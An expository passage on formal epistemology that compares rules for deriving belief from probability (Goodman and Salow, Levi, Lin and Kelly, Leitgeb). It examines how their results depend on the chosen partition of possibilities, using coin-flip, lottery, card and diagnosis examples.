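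For the hundred fair flips, a natural question is "How many heads will there be?", which has 101 answers. The most probable answer is 50, at about 0.080, followed by 49 and 51, at about 0.078 each. The answers from 41 to 59 have a total probability of about 0.943. This is just below t = 0.95, so the observer adds 40 and 60, which are equally probable, and the total rises to about 0.965. She therefore believes that the coin will land heads between 40 and 60 times.

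She therefore discards the sequence of a hundred heads but keeps every sequence with exactly fifty heads, although all these sequences are equally probable. This also explains how she can believe that the coin will land tails at least once without believing, in a lottery with 2¹⁰⁰ tickets, that ticket number 1 will lose. In the lottery, the natural question is which ticket will win, and all its answers are equally probable. If she asked for the exact sequence of flips, those answers would be equally probable too, and she would again believe nothing beyond her evidence.

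### Why extra detail does no harm

If Q stays fixed, the parts into which a world is split all fall in the same cell of Q as the original world, so the cell's probability doesn't change. The ranking of the answers is therefore unchanged, and so are the person's beliefs.

This holds for uneven refinements as well as even ones. If a forecaster asks only whether it will rain, she can divide rain into three bands or three thousand, and the probability of rain will still be 0.7 and that of no rain 0.3, so every rainy world still ranks above every dry one. The computer's owner can include the number on the screen in her model, and so represent what she may learn from it, without giving up her belief that the computer will turn on.

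The level of detail in the question still matters. The card player, whose deck is probably fair but may consist of 52 Aces of Spades, can ask three questions that match the three models of her situation, and her beliefs again depend on which one she asks. In *Belief Revision from Probability*, Goodman and Salow use her case to show that the question also affects how a discovery bears on her beliefs. Let t be 0.85. Relative to "Is the deck fair?", she believes that the deck is fair. Drawing an Ace of Spades is compatible with this belief, since a fair deck contains that card. But the draw raises the probability of the trick deck to just over 0.85, so she then believes that the deck is not fair. Most theories of belief revision prohibit reversing a belief because of a discovery that was compatible with one's beliefs. Relative to "Is the deck fair, and will I draw an Ace of Spades?", the reversal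 is less puzzling, because she had believed that she would draw a different card.

Even when the probabilities stay the same, the choice of question can also determine whether someone may disregard a fluke in advance. In the case of the bag with one fair and one double-headed coin, when the question was about the exact sequence, the person couldn't rule out beforehand that the fair coin would land heads a hundred times. Goodman and Salow point out that she can rule it out relative to "Is the coin fair, and how many heads will there be?", because a fair coin that lands heads every time is then tied for the least probable answer.

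So Goodman and Salow's account still depends on a partition, but the partition now comes from the question rather than from the description of the worlds. This is an improvement if, as they think, the question reflects something about the person or about those discussing her beliefs, and not just a modeller's choice.

### Ten coins and five questions

A question that supports strong beliefs about one topic may support only weak ones, or none, about another. At t = 0.95, the observer of the hundred flips believes, relative to "How many heads will there be?", that there will be at least forty heads. Sixty tails could still come first, so she believes only that the first heads will come by the sixty-first flip. She can believe, at t = 0.99, that the coin will land heads within the first seven flips only relative to a different question, such as "Which flip will be the first to land heads?".

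Goodman and Salow explore this trade-off with a case they call Racing for Heads. Ten people each flip their own fair coin until it lands heads. They flip at the same time, so the race lasts until the last coin lands heads. The table gives some of the observer's beliefs before the race, relative to five questions. The "shape" of the outcome is how many coins take each number of flips, regardless of which coins they are.

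| Question | Most plausible answer | Total tails at t = 0.75 | Total tails at t = 0.95 | Most flips the race can last at t = 0.75 | Most flips the race can last at t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the exact outcome? | Every coin lands heads at once | 0–13 | 0–18 | 14 | 19 |
| What is the shape of the outcome? | Six coins take one flip, three take two, one takes three | 1–15 | 0–22 | 8 | 12 |
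| How many tails are there in total? | Eight or nine (tied) | 5–14 | 2–18 | 15 | 19 |
| How long does the race last? | Four flips | 2–50 | 1–70 | 6 | 8 |
| How many coins land heads together? | Five | 3 or more | 2 or more | No limit | No limit |

People who ask a coarse question form strong beliefs about its topic. At t = 0.75, someone who asks how long the race will last believes it will be over within six flips, while someone who asks for the exact outcome allows for up to fourteen. But the first person allows for up to fifty tails, and the second for up to thirteen.

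Both effects have the same explanation. If the question is how long the race will last, all worlds in which it lasts six flips rank together. One of these is the world in which each of the ten coins takes six flips, producing fifty tails. Its probability is 2⁻⁶⁰, less than one in 10¹⁷, but it is still included because "six flips" is a fairly probable answer. Grouping worlds allows a few answers to reach the threshold, but it also includes whatever unlikely worlds those answers contain.

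A finer question doesn't always give a sensible compromise. The most probable exact outcome is that all ten coins land heads on the first flip, with probability 1/1024. Relative to the first question, the observer therefore can't rule out that all the coins finish together, even though the probability that they do, on the first flip or any later one, is only 1/1023. She can rule it out relative to the last question, but then she has no belief about the maximum number of tails.

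### Why beliefs relative to different questions need not combine

Relative to any one question, a person's beliefs satisfy closure and each has a probability of at least t, for the same reasons as in the simple theory.

Neither guarantee extends to beliefs relative to different questions. Let t be 0.95, and suppose the observer asks how many flips the first of the ten coins will take. She believes that it will take at most five, which has a probability of 31/32, or about 0.969. Relative to a separate question about each of the other coins, she believes the same about that coin. If she could combine these ten beliefs, she would believe that every coin will land heads within five flips. But the probability of that is

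(31/32)¹⁰ ≈ 0.728

With a hundred coins, the probability would be about 0.04. Someone who insists that these beliefs combine must therefore either allow belief in improbable propositions or give up many of the separate beliefs.

The observer can ask one question about all ten coins, but her beliefs about each coin then become weaker. If she asks about the exact outcome, she believes only that each coin will land heads within nineteen flips. If she asks about the length of the race, she believes that each will do so within eight.

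In *Epistemology Normalized*, Goodman and Salow apply this idea to the preface paradox. A historian may be in a position to know most of the claims in her book, even though those claims are unlikely to all be true. On their account, she knows each of these claims relative to some natural question, but there is no single question relative to which she knows them all. She may even know, relative to some question, that the book contains a mistake. Suppose it makes a thousand independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is about 0.00004, so relative to the question "How many mistakes are there?", with t = 0.95, she believes that there is at least one.

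Hong (2023), in *Prefaces, Knowledge, and Questions*, argues for a similar view from a stricter version of the paradox. Xin writes a book of things she takes herself to know, and suspects it contains several errors. God then tells her that exactly one claim in it is false. If she knew all the true claims, she could deduce which claim was false, and surely she can't. So there must be some true claim she doesn't know. She seems not to have known it before God spoke either, because the news was better than she expected and made each claim more probable, so it is hard to see how it could have destroyed her knowledge.

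Hong concludes that in any given context we do not know much, a view he calls "Socraticism". He argues that most of our statements about what people know can still be true, because they can concern different questions. When the historian says she knows an ordinary claim in her book, she is right if the context supplies a suitable question. But Socraticism is still a real concession, because she can't reason from all these pieces of knowledge together.

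Some philosophers may prefer to avoid the concession by ranking worlds along several dimensions at once. Goodman and Salow describe such a view using Bjorn, who now takes his temperature as well as weighing himself. It seems that he could learn his temperature from a good thermometer even if his scale were badly wrong, and his weight from a good scale even if his thermometer were badly wrong. But if a single ranking covers both instruments, one of these errors must be at least as plausible as the other. When the less plausible error occurs, he can't rule out the other one, so he doesn't gain knowledge from the instrument that is working.

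A question-relative ranking avoids this result because we can ask about Bjorn's weight and temperature separately. A multi-dimensional ranking makes the two mishaps incomparable and lets Bjorn combine what he knows about both subjects. But it also implies that if he had hundreds of reliable instruments that all happened to work properly, he would know that none was badly wrong, however improbable this was on his evidence. Goodman and Salow do not choose between the two approaches. The choice depends on whether it is worse to know something improbable or to know two things without knowing both together.

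### An entrant with one ticket too few

Goodman and Salow raise an objection to how they apply the threshold. Alice holds 999 tickets in a fair lottery, and each of a million other entrants holds 1,000. Suppose the question is who will win, and the threshold t is 0.99. The million others are tied as the most probable winners, with a total probability of about 0.999999. This exceeds the threshold, so an observer believes that Alice will lose but doesn't believe this of anyone else.

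It seems odd that one missing ticket should make this difference. To make it look worse, Goodman and Salow add another losing entrant, Bob, who holds 1,001 tickets. If Alice and Bob both lose, the observer can know that Alice will lose but not that Bob will, although their chances are almost the same. (There is nothing odd about believing that Alice will lose relative to "How many tickets does the winner hold?", since it is almost certain that the winner doesn't hold 999.)

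The trouble is that the rule adds up the probabilities of everyone ahead of Alice, without checking how far behind any one of them she is. Goodman and Salow therefore consider a second condition. For a world w to be sufficiently more plausible than a world v, it must also be sufficiently more likely:

1 − λ(v)/λ(w) ≥ t

Here λ(w), the likeliness of w, is the probability of w's answer to Q. At t = 0.99, v's answer can be at most a hundredth as probable as w's. Alice's chance is 99.9 per cent of an ordinary rival's, so the observer can no longer disregard her. Without Bob in the lottery, Alice would have to hold ten tickets or fewer for the observer to believe that she will lose.

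The extra condition leaves some earlier results unchanged. Someone watching a fair coin until it lands heads still believes, at t = 0.99, that this will happen within seven flips. But the condition weakens other beliefs. For the hundred flips at t = 0.95, the observer now rules out an answer only if it is at most a twentieth as probable as fifty heads. Thirty-eight heads is about 5.6 per cent as probable as fifty, so the observer believes only that there will be between 38 and 62 heads, although the range from 40 to 60 would have been probable enough.

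In their 2021 paper, Goodman and Salow find the strengthened condition more attractive than the original but leave it out of the main discussion for simplicity. They are more ambivalent in *Belief revision normalized*, because with the extra condition a person's beliefs no longer correspond to the smallest suitable set of answers that reaches the threshold. That simple description was one of the account's attractions.

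### A belief that no discovery would leave intact

A different problem arises when evidence rules out part of an answer to a question but not all of it. In Goodman and Salow's example, Celebrity Hike, 101 celebrities are hiking, and a paparazzo following them finds a hiking pole with fingerprints on it. He knows that Michael Jackson always hikes with a glove on his right hand and Beyoncé with one on her left. The fingerprints are therefore equally likely to have come from any of 200 hands, two for each of the other 99 celebrities and one each for Michael and Beyoncé.

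Suppose the question is who dropped the pole and t is 0.99. Each of the 99 others has a probability of 2/200, or 0.01, while Michael and Beyoncé have 0.005 each. Together, the 99 others have a probability of 0.99, which meets the threshold, so the paparazzo believes that one of them dropped it.

He then looks more closely and finds that the prints come from a left hand. This rules out Beyoncé and leaves a hundred equally probable left hands, one of them Michael's. All the remaining answers tie, so he no longer believes that it was someone other than Michael or Beyoncé. If the prints had come from a right hand, Beyoncé would have tied with the 99 others, and he would also have lost the belief. So he was certain to lose his original belief once he learned which hand it was.

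The probability of what he believed is the same before the discovery (198/200) and after it (99/100). He loses the belief only because the one remaining gloved celebrity used to be half as probable as each of the others and is now equally probable.

The strengthened condition would prevent this result, since at t = 0.99 an answer can't be disregarded just for being half as probable as a rival. But similar cases remain possible, and Goodman and Salow note that adding the condition makes little difference to which general principles of belief revision hold.

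They also reply that such examples are "elusive". Once we start thinking about which hand left the prints, it is natural to ask which hand of which celebrity it was. Relative to that question, all 200 answers tie, so the paparazzo had no belief to lose. This may explain why the case is uncomfortable to describe, but it doesn't show that the original question was illegitimate.

Goodman and Salow also can't avoid all such cases by requiring the question to be fine enough to capture every possible discovery. *Belief Revision from Probability* uses the hundred flips to explain why. If the first flip lands tails, 49 heads becomes more probable than 51, although neither is ruled out. Discoveries about single flips have this kind of effect on every natural question except the one that asks for the exact sequence, and relative to that question the observer can't believe anything about the outcome.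 Goodman and Salow therefore accept that someone can sometimes lose a belief whatever they learn.

### Yellow dots and lottery tickets

In *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, Smith argues that relativity to a question has further problems. Suppose an observer is about to see a hundred fair coins flipped, and t is 0.9. Relative to the number of heads, she may believe that between 42 and 58 coins will land heads. She then discovers that half of the coins have a yellow dot on the heads side and the other half have one on the tails side. The dots don't affect how the coins land.

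If she now asks how many heads and how many yellow dots will be showing, she may believe only that there will be between 40 and 60 of each. Her belief about the heads has weakened because of something irrelevant to them. Goodman and Salow can answer that, relative to each question, she may believe exactly what she could before. The discovery only draws attention to a different question, and so changes what she can truly say about her beliefs. Smith recognises this reply, but finds it hard to accept that the dots should have even that effect.

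His other objection is that such beliefs seem to justify irrational actions. In a lottery decided by a hundred coin flips, there is one ticket for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. My ticket has a sequence with 59 heads, and my friend Bruce's has one with 58. Relative to the question of how many heads there will be, I may believe that my ticket will lose, but not that Bruce's will. It seems that I should then want to exchange tickets, and perhaps even pay Bruce to do so. That would be irrational, because both tickets have the same chance of winning.

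Changing the question makes matters worse. I could instead ask how many flips will match the sequence on Bruce's ticket. His ticket wins only if all one hundred match, which is extremely improbable. If my sequence matches his in about half the places, I may then believe that his ticket will lose but not that mine will. I therefore seem to have reason to exchange the tickets under one question and reason not to under the other, but whether I should exchange them can't depend on which question someone has in mind.

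Goodman and Salow could reply that people should base such decisions on probabilities. The tickets are equally likely to win the same prize, so their expected utilities are equal and I have no reason to pay for an exchange. This gives the right advice relative to every question, but it weakens the connection between belief and action. I can justifiably believe that my ticket will lose and still have no reason to prefer one that, for all I believe, might win. Smith allows that it can be irrational to act on a justified belief when the stakes are high, but he doesn't think they are high here.

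## Do other rules that derive belief from probability depend on the partition too?

Goodman and Salow decide whether to discard an answer by adding up the probabilities of all the more probable answers. Isaac Levi instead compared each answer's probability with the average, while Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, compare it with that of the most probable answer. Hannes Leitgeb requires a belief to stay probable whatever compatible information we learn. The results of all these rules depend on how the list of answers divides the possibilities, though some rules are affected much more than others. Adding a few independent coin flips to the worlds makes no difference under Lin and Kelly's rule, but it can eliminate every inductive belief under Leitgeb's.

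### Weighing truth against content

In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), Levi treated accepting a belief as a decision. As Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, explains, a person begins with an "ultimate partition", a list of the k strongest answers that interest her. She wants to accept something true, but she also wants it to be informative. If a is the weight she gives to truth, the expected value of accepting a proposition A that leaves m answers open is

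a × P(A) + (1 − a) × (1 − m/k)

Suppose she considers leaving one more answer, h, open. This makes her more likely to be right, which is worth a × P(h), but costs her (1 − a)/k in content. She therefore does better to reject h exactly when

P(h) < b/k, where b = (1 − a)/a

With k answers, the average probability is 1/k, so she rejects every answer whose probability is below a fixed fraction b of that average. Levi called b her boldness. It lies between 0 and 1 because he required any true answer to be better than any false one, however informative the false one is.

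Ida's bent coin lands heads nine times in ten. Her four worlds have an average probability of 0.25. If she is as bold as possible, she rejects every world except HH and believes that both flips land heads. With b = 0.3, the cutoff is 0.075, so she rejects only TT.

Seidenfeld stresses that a high probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceptance under this rule. Suppose one entrant in a lottery holds 199 of 10,000 tickets and ninety-nine others hold 99 each. The average chance of winning is 0.01, and each of the others has a chance of 0.0099. With b = 1, an observer rejects all ninety-nine and believes that the first entrant will win, even though the probability of that is about 0.02.

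This is a problem only for a bold person. Each answer she rejects has a probability below b/k, and she rejects fewer than k of them, so together they have a probability below b. Everything she believes therefore has a probability above 1 − b, which is 0.95 when b = 0.05. Goodman and Salow object that Levi's rule doesn't guarantee high probability, which is true of the rule in general but not when b is small.

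### A belief that every card overturns

Ian Hacking raised a stranger difficulty for Levi in 1967, which Goodman and Salow call Drawing a Card. There are 65 decks on a table. Thirteen are fair, and the other 52 are trick decks, each consisting of 52 copies of a different card. Someone picks a deck at random, shuffles it and draws a card.

Suppose her question is which of the 53 types of deck she picked. "Fair" has a probability of 13/65, or 0.2, and each type of trick deck has 1/65, or about 0.015. The average probability is 1/53, or about 0.019. If b is above 53/65, or about 0.82, she rejects every trick deck and believes that her deck is fair.

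Now she draws the seven of hearts. This rules out 51 types of trick deck. A fair deck would have produced this card one time in 52, and the remaining trick deck was certain to, so the fair deck's probability is

(0.2 × 1/52) / (0.2 × 1/52 + 1/65) = 0.2

The trick deck now has a probability of 0.8. With two answers left, the cutoff is b/2, so at the same boldness she rejects "fair" and believes that she has a trick deck. Any other card would have had the same effect, so she was bound to reverse her belief even though the probability that her deck is fair stayed at 0.2.

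Under Lin and Kelly's rule, she rejects an answer when some rival is more than c times as probable, where c is a fixed number greater than 1. Before the draw, "fair" is thirteen times as probable as any rival, and after it, the trick deck is four times as probable as "fair". If c is below 4, she reverses her belief in the same way.

This can't happen if a belief must be more probable than its negation. The probability that the deck is fair is an average of the probabilities it would have after each possible card, weighted by how likely each card is. If it starts above one half, it must stay above one half after at least one card. Under Goodman and Salow's own rule with a threshold of 0.75, for instance, she can have no belief about the deck before the draw, and afterwards she believes that it is a trick deck.

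The case is less damaging if belief means only a best guess. Goodman and Salow accept that a person's best guess about the type of deck will change no matter which card she draws. They are interested in a stronger kind of belief that aims at knowledge.

As with the computer's ten-digit number, the trouble comes from an uneven division. "Trick deck" has a probability of 0.8, but the question splits it into 52 answers and leaves "fair" whole. This time, adding detail helps. If she also asks which card she will draw, "fair" splits into 52 answers too, each with a probability of about 0.004, and each trick deck is four times as probable as any of these. With c below 4, or b above 0.4, she then believes from the start that she has a trick deck, and drawing a card doesn't change her mind.

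### Beliefs that keep pace with probabilities

Lin and Kelly can say more in favour of the finer question, because their theory allows new information only if it is an answer to the question or a disjunction of answers. This restriction comes from their view that people form beliefs partly so that they can reason with them directly, without consulting probabilities at every step. That works only if two procedures agree. One is to condition the probabilities on the new information and then derive beliefs from them. The other is to take the original plausibility ordering, delete the answers that the information rules out, and believe that one of the most plausible remaining answers is true. A rule "tracks" conditioning if the two always agree.

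Lin and Kelly achieve this by defining plausibility in terms of odds. One answer is more plausible than another when it is more than c times as probable. Conditioning on a disjunction of answers leaves the ratios between the surviving answers unchanged, so it also leaves the ordering unchanged. An answer H is rejected when

P(most probable answer) / P(H) > c

This is essentially the ratio test that Goodman and Salow consider adding to their own rule, with c = 100 corresponding to t = 0.99. At that setting, someone watching a fair coin being flipped until it lands heads will again believe that heads will come up within seven flips.

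Under this rule a person can lose a belief when she learns something compatible with it, and Lin and Kelly think she should. In their example, at most one of two friends owns a Ford. Nogot has shown his car keys and licence, while Havit has done nothing. Suppose the probability is 0.6 that Nogot owns one, 0.22 that Havit does and 0.18 that neither does, and let c be 3. The first possibility is more than three times as probable as the third, but less than three times as probable as the second, so we believe that one of the two owns a Ford. Then we learn that Nogot was pretending. This is compatible with our belief, but the two remaining possibilities are now almost equally probable, so we suspend judgement. That seems right, because we believed that somebody owned a Ford mainly because of Nogot.

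Their main theorem shows that the loss is no accident. Suppose a question has at least three answers, and a rule:

- never leads to contradictory beliefs,
- sometimes allows belief in each single answer, and sometimes only in a disjunction, in both cases over more than isolated distributions,
- never withdraws belief in a single answer when probability shifts to that answer from all the others in proportion.

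If such a rule tracks conditioning, it can't also revise beliefs merely by adding compatible information to them. Standard theories of belief revision require this kind of revision, so anyone who accepts them must reject either tracking or one of these modest conditions.

Levi had described this odds rule in 1996. According to Lin and Kelly, he rejected it because it lacked the kind of decision-theoretic justification his earlier rule had.

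### The computer that fails to start

If the question has to include whatever a person may learn, the computer's owner must also ask about the number. The blank screen then has a probability of 0.00001, about 100,001 times that of any world in which the computer turns on. Unless c is at least that large, she rejects all ten billion such worlds and believes that her computer is broken. Under Goodman and Salow's simple theory, she only suspends judgement.

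She could avoid this by raising c above 100,001, but then she would reject nothing here, and so still would not believe that the computer will turn on. She would also become very cautious in other cases. If a fair coin were flipped until it landed heads, she would believe only that this would happen within seventeen flips.

Goodman and Salow write that Levi's theory makes essentially the same predictions as Lin and Kelly's, but in the computer's case the two agree only at an extreme setting. There are 10¹⁰ + 1 answers, and each world in which the computer turns on has about 0.99999 times the average probability. Under Levi's rule, the results are:

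| Boldness | What the owner believes |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.99999 | Nothing beyond her evidence |
| Above about 0.99999 | The computer is broken |

She never believes that the computer will turn on, because the blank screen is far more probable than the average answer, so she never rules it out. In general, when a working computer might display any of a very large number of equally probable numbers, she believes that it is broken only if her boldness exceeds the probability that it works. Her rule therefore fails in far fewer cases than Lin and Kelly's.

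Both theories have a more general version that could give the right result. Levi let the content of a proposition depend on a measure M, with the formula above as the special case in which every answer counts equally. By the same calculation as before, a person should reject h when

P(h) < b × M(h)

Let M give 1/2 to the blank screen and divide the other 1/2 equally among the ten billion numbers. At any boldness above 0.00002, she now rejects the blank screen and keeps every number, so she believes that the computer will turn on. Lin and Kelly similarly allow a theorist to weight answers by content before comparing them. They observe that quantum mechanics has more content than the catch-all hypothesis "anything else". If each number has a weight of 1 and the blank screen has a weight of one in ten billion, the blank screen is rejected for any c up to nearly 100,000.

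These repairs work because they treat "it turns on" and "it doesn't" as equally informative. A theorist who sets the weights this way has in effect gone back to asking whether the computer will turn on, so the weights now do what the choice of partition did before.

### Beliefs that stay probable

Leitgeb instead requires a person's beliefs to correspond to a stable set of worlds. He calls a set X stable, for a number r of at least one half, if the probability of X stays above r when one learns any proposition that is compatible with X and has positive probability.

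There is a simple test for this. The worst news for X is that the actual world is either outside X or is one particular world w in X. X then has a probability of P(w)/(P(w) + P(outside X)), so it is stable exactly when, for every world w in X,

P(w) > r/(1 − r) × P(outside X)

With r = 1/2, each world in X must be more probable than all the worlds outside X put together.

This condition is demanding, but it lets a person believe exactly the propositions above a certain probability while keeping her beliefs consistent and closed under logic, which a threshold on probability alone usually can't achieve. If a proposition leaves out a world w of a stable set X, its probability is at most 1 − P(w), which is less than P(X) because P(w) is greater than P(outside X). So every proposition at least as probable as X contains all of X, and a person whose beliefs correspond to X believes exactly the propositions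 with a probability of at least P(X).

There may be several stable sets, and they are always nested. Staffel notes that Leitgeb first let the strongest available proposition determine a person's threshold, but later left the choice open. His first approach amounts to choosing the smallest stable set.

Stable sets are easy to find in a "big-stepped" distribution, where every world is more probable than all lower-ranked worlds put together, as with 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. At r = 1/2, the most probable worlds form a stable set however many of them one includes. *Belief Revision in a Probabilistic Setting*, by Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues, traces the idea to a 1994 paper by Paul Snow and to work by Salem Benferhat and others in 1999, both earlier than Leitgeb's theory. Distinguishing worlds by the result of a single fair coin flip is enough to spoil such a distribution, because it splits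 each world into two equally probable ones.

Leitgeb's full theory also requires people who learn something compatible with their beliefs to add it without giving any of those beliefs up. Goodman and Salow show that stability doesn't guarantee this. Suppose three worlds have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is always 0.8. The first two form a stable set, so one believes that the third is false. But if one learns that the second is false, the probability of the first rises to only about 0.71, so one no longer believes that the third is false. Leitgeb avoids such losses by letting the threshold vary with the evidence.

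### A diagnosis and two coins

An example from Delgrande and colleagues can be used to show that stability fails under even refinement. A patient has arthritis with probability 0.1. Arthritis makes a sore back and swollen fingers more likely, but the two symptoms are independent given whether the patient has arthritis. Of the eight possible worlds, the most probable, at 0.7695, is the one where the patient has neither arthritis nor either symptom.

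Delgrande and colleagues use r = 1/2. The seven worlds with at least one illness have a total probability of 0.2305, so the no-illness world forms a stable set by itself, and the doctor believes that the patient has none of the three conditions.

The calculation below takes only these probabilities from them. Suppose the doctor's worlds also specify how some fair coins land in another room. One coin splits each world into two equally probable parts, and two coins split it into four. A stable set can't include a world and leave out one that is at least as probable. So we need only consider sets that start with the most probable world and work down, and equal parts of an old world have to go in together. Each row of the table adds one more old world to the set. The set is stable if its least probable world is more probable than all the worlds outside it combined.

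| World added | Outside the set | Added world, no coins | Each half, one coin | Each quarter, two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No illness | 0.2305 | **0.7695** | **0.3848** | 0.1924 |
| Sore back only | 0.1450 | 0.0855 | 0.0428 | 0.0214 |
| All three conditions | 0.1000 | 0.0450 | 0.0225 | 0.0113 |
| Swollen fingers only | 0.0595 | 0.0405 | 0.0203 | 0.0101 |
| Arthritis and sore back | 0.0295 | **0.0300** | 0.0150 | 0.0075 |
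| Arthritis and swollen fingers | 0.0145 | **0.0150** | 0.0075 | 0.0038 |
| Arthritis only | 0.0045 | **0.0100** | **0.0050** | 0.0025 |
| Both symptoms, no arthritis | 0 | **0.0045** | **0.0023** | **0.0011** |

Bold figures mark stable sets. Delgrande and colleagues omit the one that ends with arthritis and swollen fingers, which is only narrowly stable. With one coin, the doctor can still believe that the patient is well, since 0.3848 is more than 0.2305. With two coins, each part of the no-illness world has a probability of only 0.1924, and no later set is stable until it contains every world. The doctor loses every inductive belief, including the belief that the patient doesn't have arthritis, which still has a probability of 0.9.

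The same thing happens in general. Suppose we add m independent fair coins. A stable set contains all 2ᵐ equal parts of some old world, so its least probable world has a probability of at most P(X)/2ᵐ. Everything outside X must be less probable than that, which means that

P(X) > 2ᵐ/(2ᵐ + 1)

With two coins, a belief must have a probability above 0.8, and with ten, above 0.999. A larger r makes the requirement stricter. Recording enough coin flips will therefore eliminate any belief that isn't certain.

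This happens because the test compares the probability of a single world inside the set with the total probability of all the worlds outside it. Splitting worlds lowers the single world's probability but leaves the total unchanged. Lin and Kelly compare one answer with another, so equal splitting affects both sides alike.

Stability also gives implausible results without any added coins. Suppose someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The probability that this takes exactly n flips is 1/2ⁿ, and so is the probability that it takes more than n. Because the first is never greater than the second, only the whole space is stable, and there is no number of flips within which an observer can believe that the coin will land heads. If the probability of heads is 0.51, the smallest stable set contains only the world with one flip, and an observer who adopts it believes that the first flip will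 land heads. If the probability is 0.49, she again can't believe anything about how many flips it will take. It is hard to accept that such a small difference in bias should decide whether she can believe that the first flip will land heads.

Goodman and Salow regard the sceptical result for the fair coin as a reason to reject the theory. They report that Hans Rott raised similar concerns in 2017, and again with Igor Douven in 2018. The doctor's example suggests that realistic models would also give sceptical results. If a person's worlds record just twenty independent matters, each as uncertain as a fair coin toss, she can't believe anything with a probability below 0.999999.

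### Which kinds of detail do the damage

Levi's rule doesn't have this problem with fair coins. Adding a fair coin halves the probability of every answer and doubles the number of answers, so the average probability also halves. But refinements can also add alternatives that are not equally probable, and some of these refinements change what a person believes under his rule.

Suppose Ida's worlds also record the roll of a loaded ten-sided die, which lands on one face with probability 0.91 and on each of the others with probability 0.01. With b = 0.3, her cutoff falls from 0.075 to 0.0075. The world where the bent coin lands tails twice and the die lands on its likeliest face has probability 0.0091, which is above the new cutoff, so she does not rule it out. Ida no longer believes that at least one flip lands heads, although the die has nothing to do with the coin. She loses the same belief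 under Goodman and Salow's simple theory at t = 0.95, because the worlds more probable than this one have a total probability of only about 0.90.

Under Lin and Kelly's rule, the die makes no difference to her beliefs about the coin. The most probable part of each old world is the one where the die lands on its most likely face, and the ratios between the probabilities of these parts are the same as those between the probabilities of the old worlds. So at c = 50, she rejects TT with or without the die.

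| Detail added to the worlds | Simple theory | Levi | Lin and Kelly | Leitgeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with equally probable alternatives | No change | No change | No change | Beliefs can disappear |
| Independent, with unequal alternatives | Beliefs can change | Beliefs can change | No change | Beliefs can change |
| Uneven | Beliefs can change | Beliefs can change | Beliefs can change | Beliefs can change |

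The table covers only propositions already expressible in the model, and adding detail can also produce absurd new beliefs. In an example from Goodman and Salow, a bag contains either five red balls and five black ones, or six red and four black, with equal probability. Someone will draw a ball a hundred times, replacing it each time. In the most probable world, the bag has six red balls and every draw is red. Each black draw makes a world with this bag less probable by a factor of 1.5. At c = 100, Lin and Kelly's rule therefore excludes worlds with twelve or more black draws, along with every world where the bag has five balls of each colour. A person who follows the rule believes that the bag has six red balls and that at least 89 draws will be red, which together have a probability of less than one in ten billion.

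Goodman and Salow make the same objection to Levi, but it fails with these numbers because each sequence of draws from the balanced bag has exactly the average probability, so even the boldest person rules none of them out.

### Is dependence on a partition a fault?

Defenders of these rules know that their results depend on a partition, and they don't see this as a problem. For Levi, it follows from treating acceptance as a decision. Seidenfeld explains that choosing an ultimate partition is a judgement about cognitive value, namely that a finer partition would add no information relevant to the person's inquiry and a coarser one would lose some. Levi had argued in the early 1960s that scientists can have such values without letting economic, ethical or political ones decide what they accept. On his view, two people with the same evidence and probabilities may reasonably accept different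 things because they want to find out different things.

Lin and Kelly also make acceptance relative to a question, and mention a technical advantage of doing so. If probabilities need only add up over finitely many alternatives, there is always some partition on which a proposition is less probable than it would be given any one of the cells. Any sensible rule would then sometimes have a person accept a proposition after learning which cell is true, whichever cell that is, but not before. If acceptance is relative to one question, this need not happen for the question she is asking.

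According to Staffel, Leitgeb stressed the fineness of the partition in 2014, though not in his earlier paper. He regards the partition as part of the context in which a person reasons, and uses this to explain our beliefs about lotteries. Someone who asks only whether ticket 1 will win can believe that it will lose. If she asks which ticket will win, she can't believe this, because every ticket is equally likely to win. She never has to combine beliefs about a million separate tickets, because those beliefs belong to different contexts.

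Goodman and Salow say that it is hard for any theory to turn a probability distribution into a qualitative summary without depending on a partition. They compare this to classical statistics, where the result of a test depends on which statistic the experimenter chooses. If they are right, partition dependence alone can't be a decisive objection to any of these rules.

But some kinds of dependence are easier to defend than others. A question about the exact number on a screen differs in a systematic way from a question about whether the computer will turn on, and it may be reasonable for people who ask them to have different beliefs. The doctor's case is harder to defend. Leitgeb can reply that the doctor wasn't asking about the coins, and that she may believe the patient is well relative to a question about symptoms alone. But if she then considers the symptoms and the coins together, she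 has to give up that belief. Under Lin and Kelly's rule with c = 8, she could consider both and keep it.

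## What happens when the possible answers form a continuum?

Nearly every question so far has had answers that we could list, each with some probability. The answers to "How much does Bjorn weigh?" instead form a continuum. Even after his bathroom scale reads 175.4 pounds, the probability that he weighs exactly 175.4 pounds is zero, as is the probability that he weighs exactly 300. If we ranked these answers by probability, they would all tie, and Bjorn could believe nothing about his weight beyond what his evidence entails.

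### Probability per pound

Intervals of weights can have positive probabilities even though each exact weight has a probability of zero. Suppose the scale's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one pound. Given the reading, the probability that Bjorn's weight is within one pound of 175.4 is about 0.68, and the probability that it is within two pounds is about 0.9545. The table shows what happens as we narrow an interval around 175.4 pounds and another around 177.4.

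| Width of interval | Probability around 175.4 | Divided by width | Probability around 177.4 | Divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pound | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 pounds | 0.0399 | 0.399 | 0.0054 | 0.054 |
| 0.01 pounds | 0.00399 | 0.399 | 0.00054 | 0.054 |

As an interval narrows, its probability shrinks towards zero, but the probability divided by the interval's width approaches a fixed number called the probability density. This is the probability per pound near a given weight. On a graph, it is the height of the bell curve, and the probability of an interval is the area under the curve between its ends. Unlike a probability, a density can be greater than 1. If the standard deviation were a tenth of a pound, the density at 175.4 pounds would be about 4 per pound.

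Goodman and Salow propose to rank answers by density when each has a probability of zero. The theorist first assigns every answer a number, using what they call a measuring function. The obvious choice for Bjorn is his weight in pounds. The rest of the theory stays the same, so Bjorn discards an answer if the denser answers have a total probability of at least t. With t = 0.9545, he keeps the weights within two standard deviations of the reading, and believes he weighs between 173.4 and 177.4 pounds.

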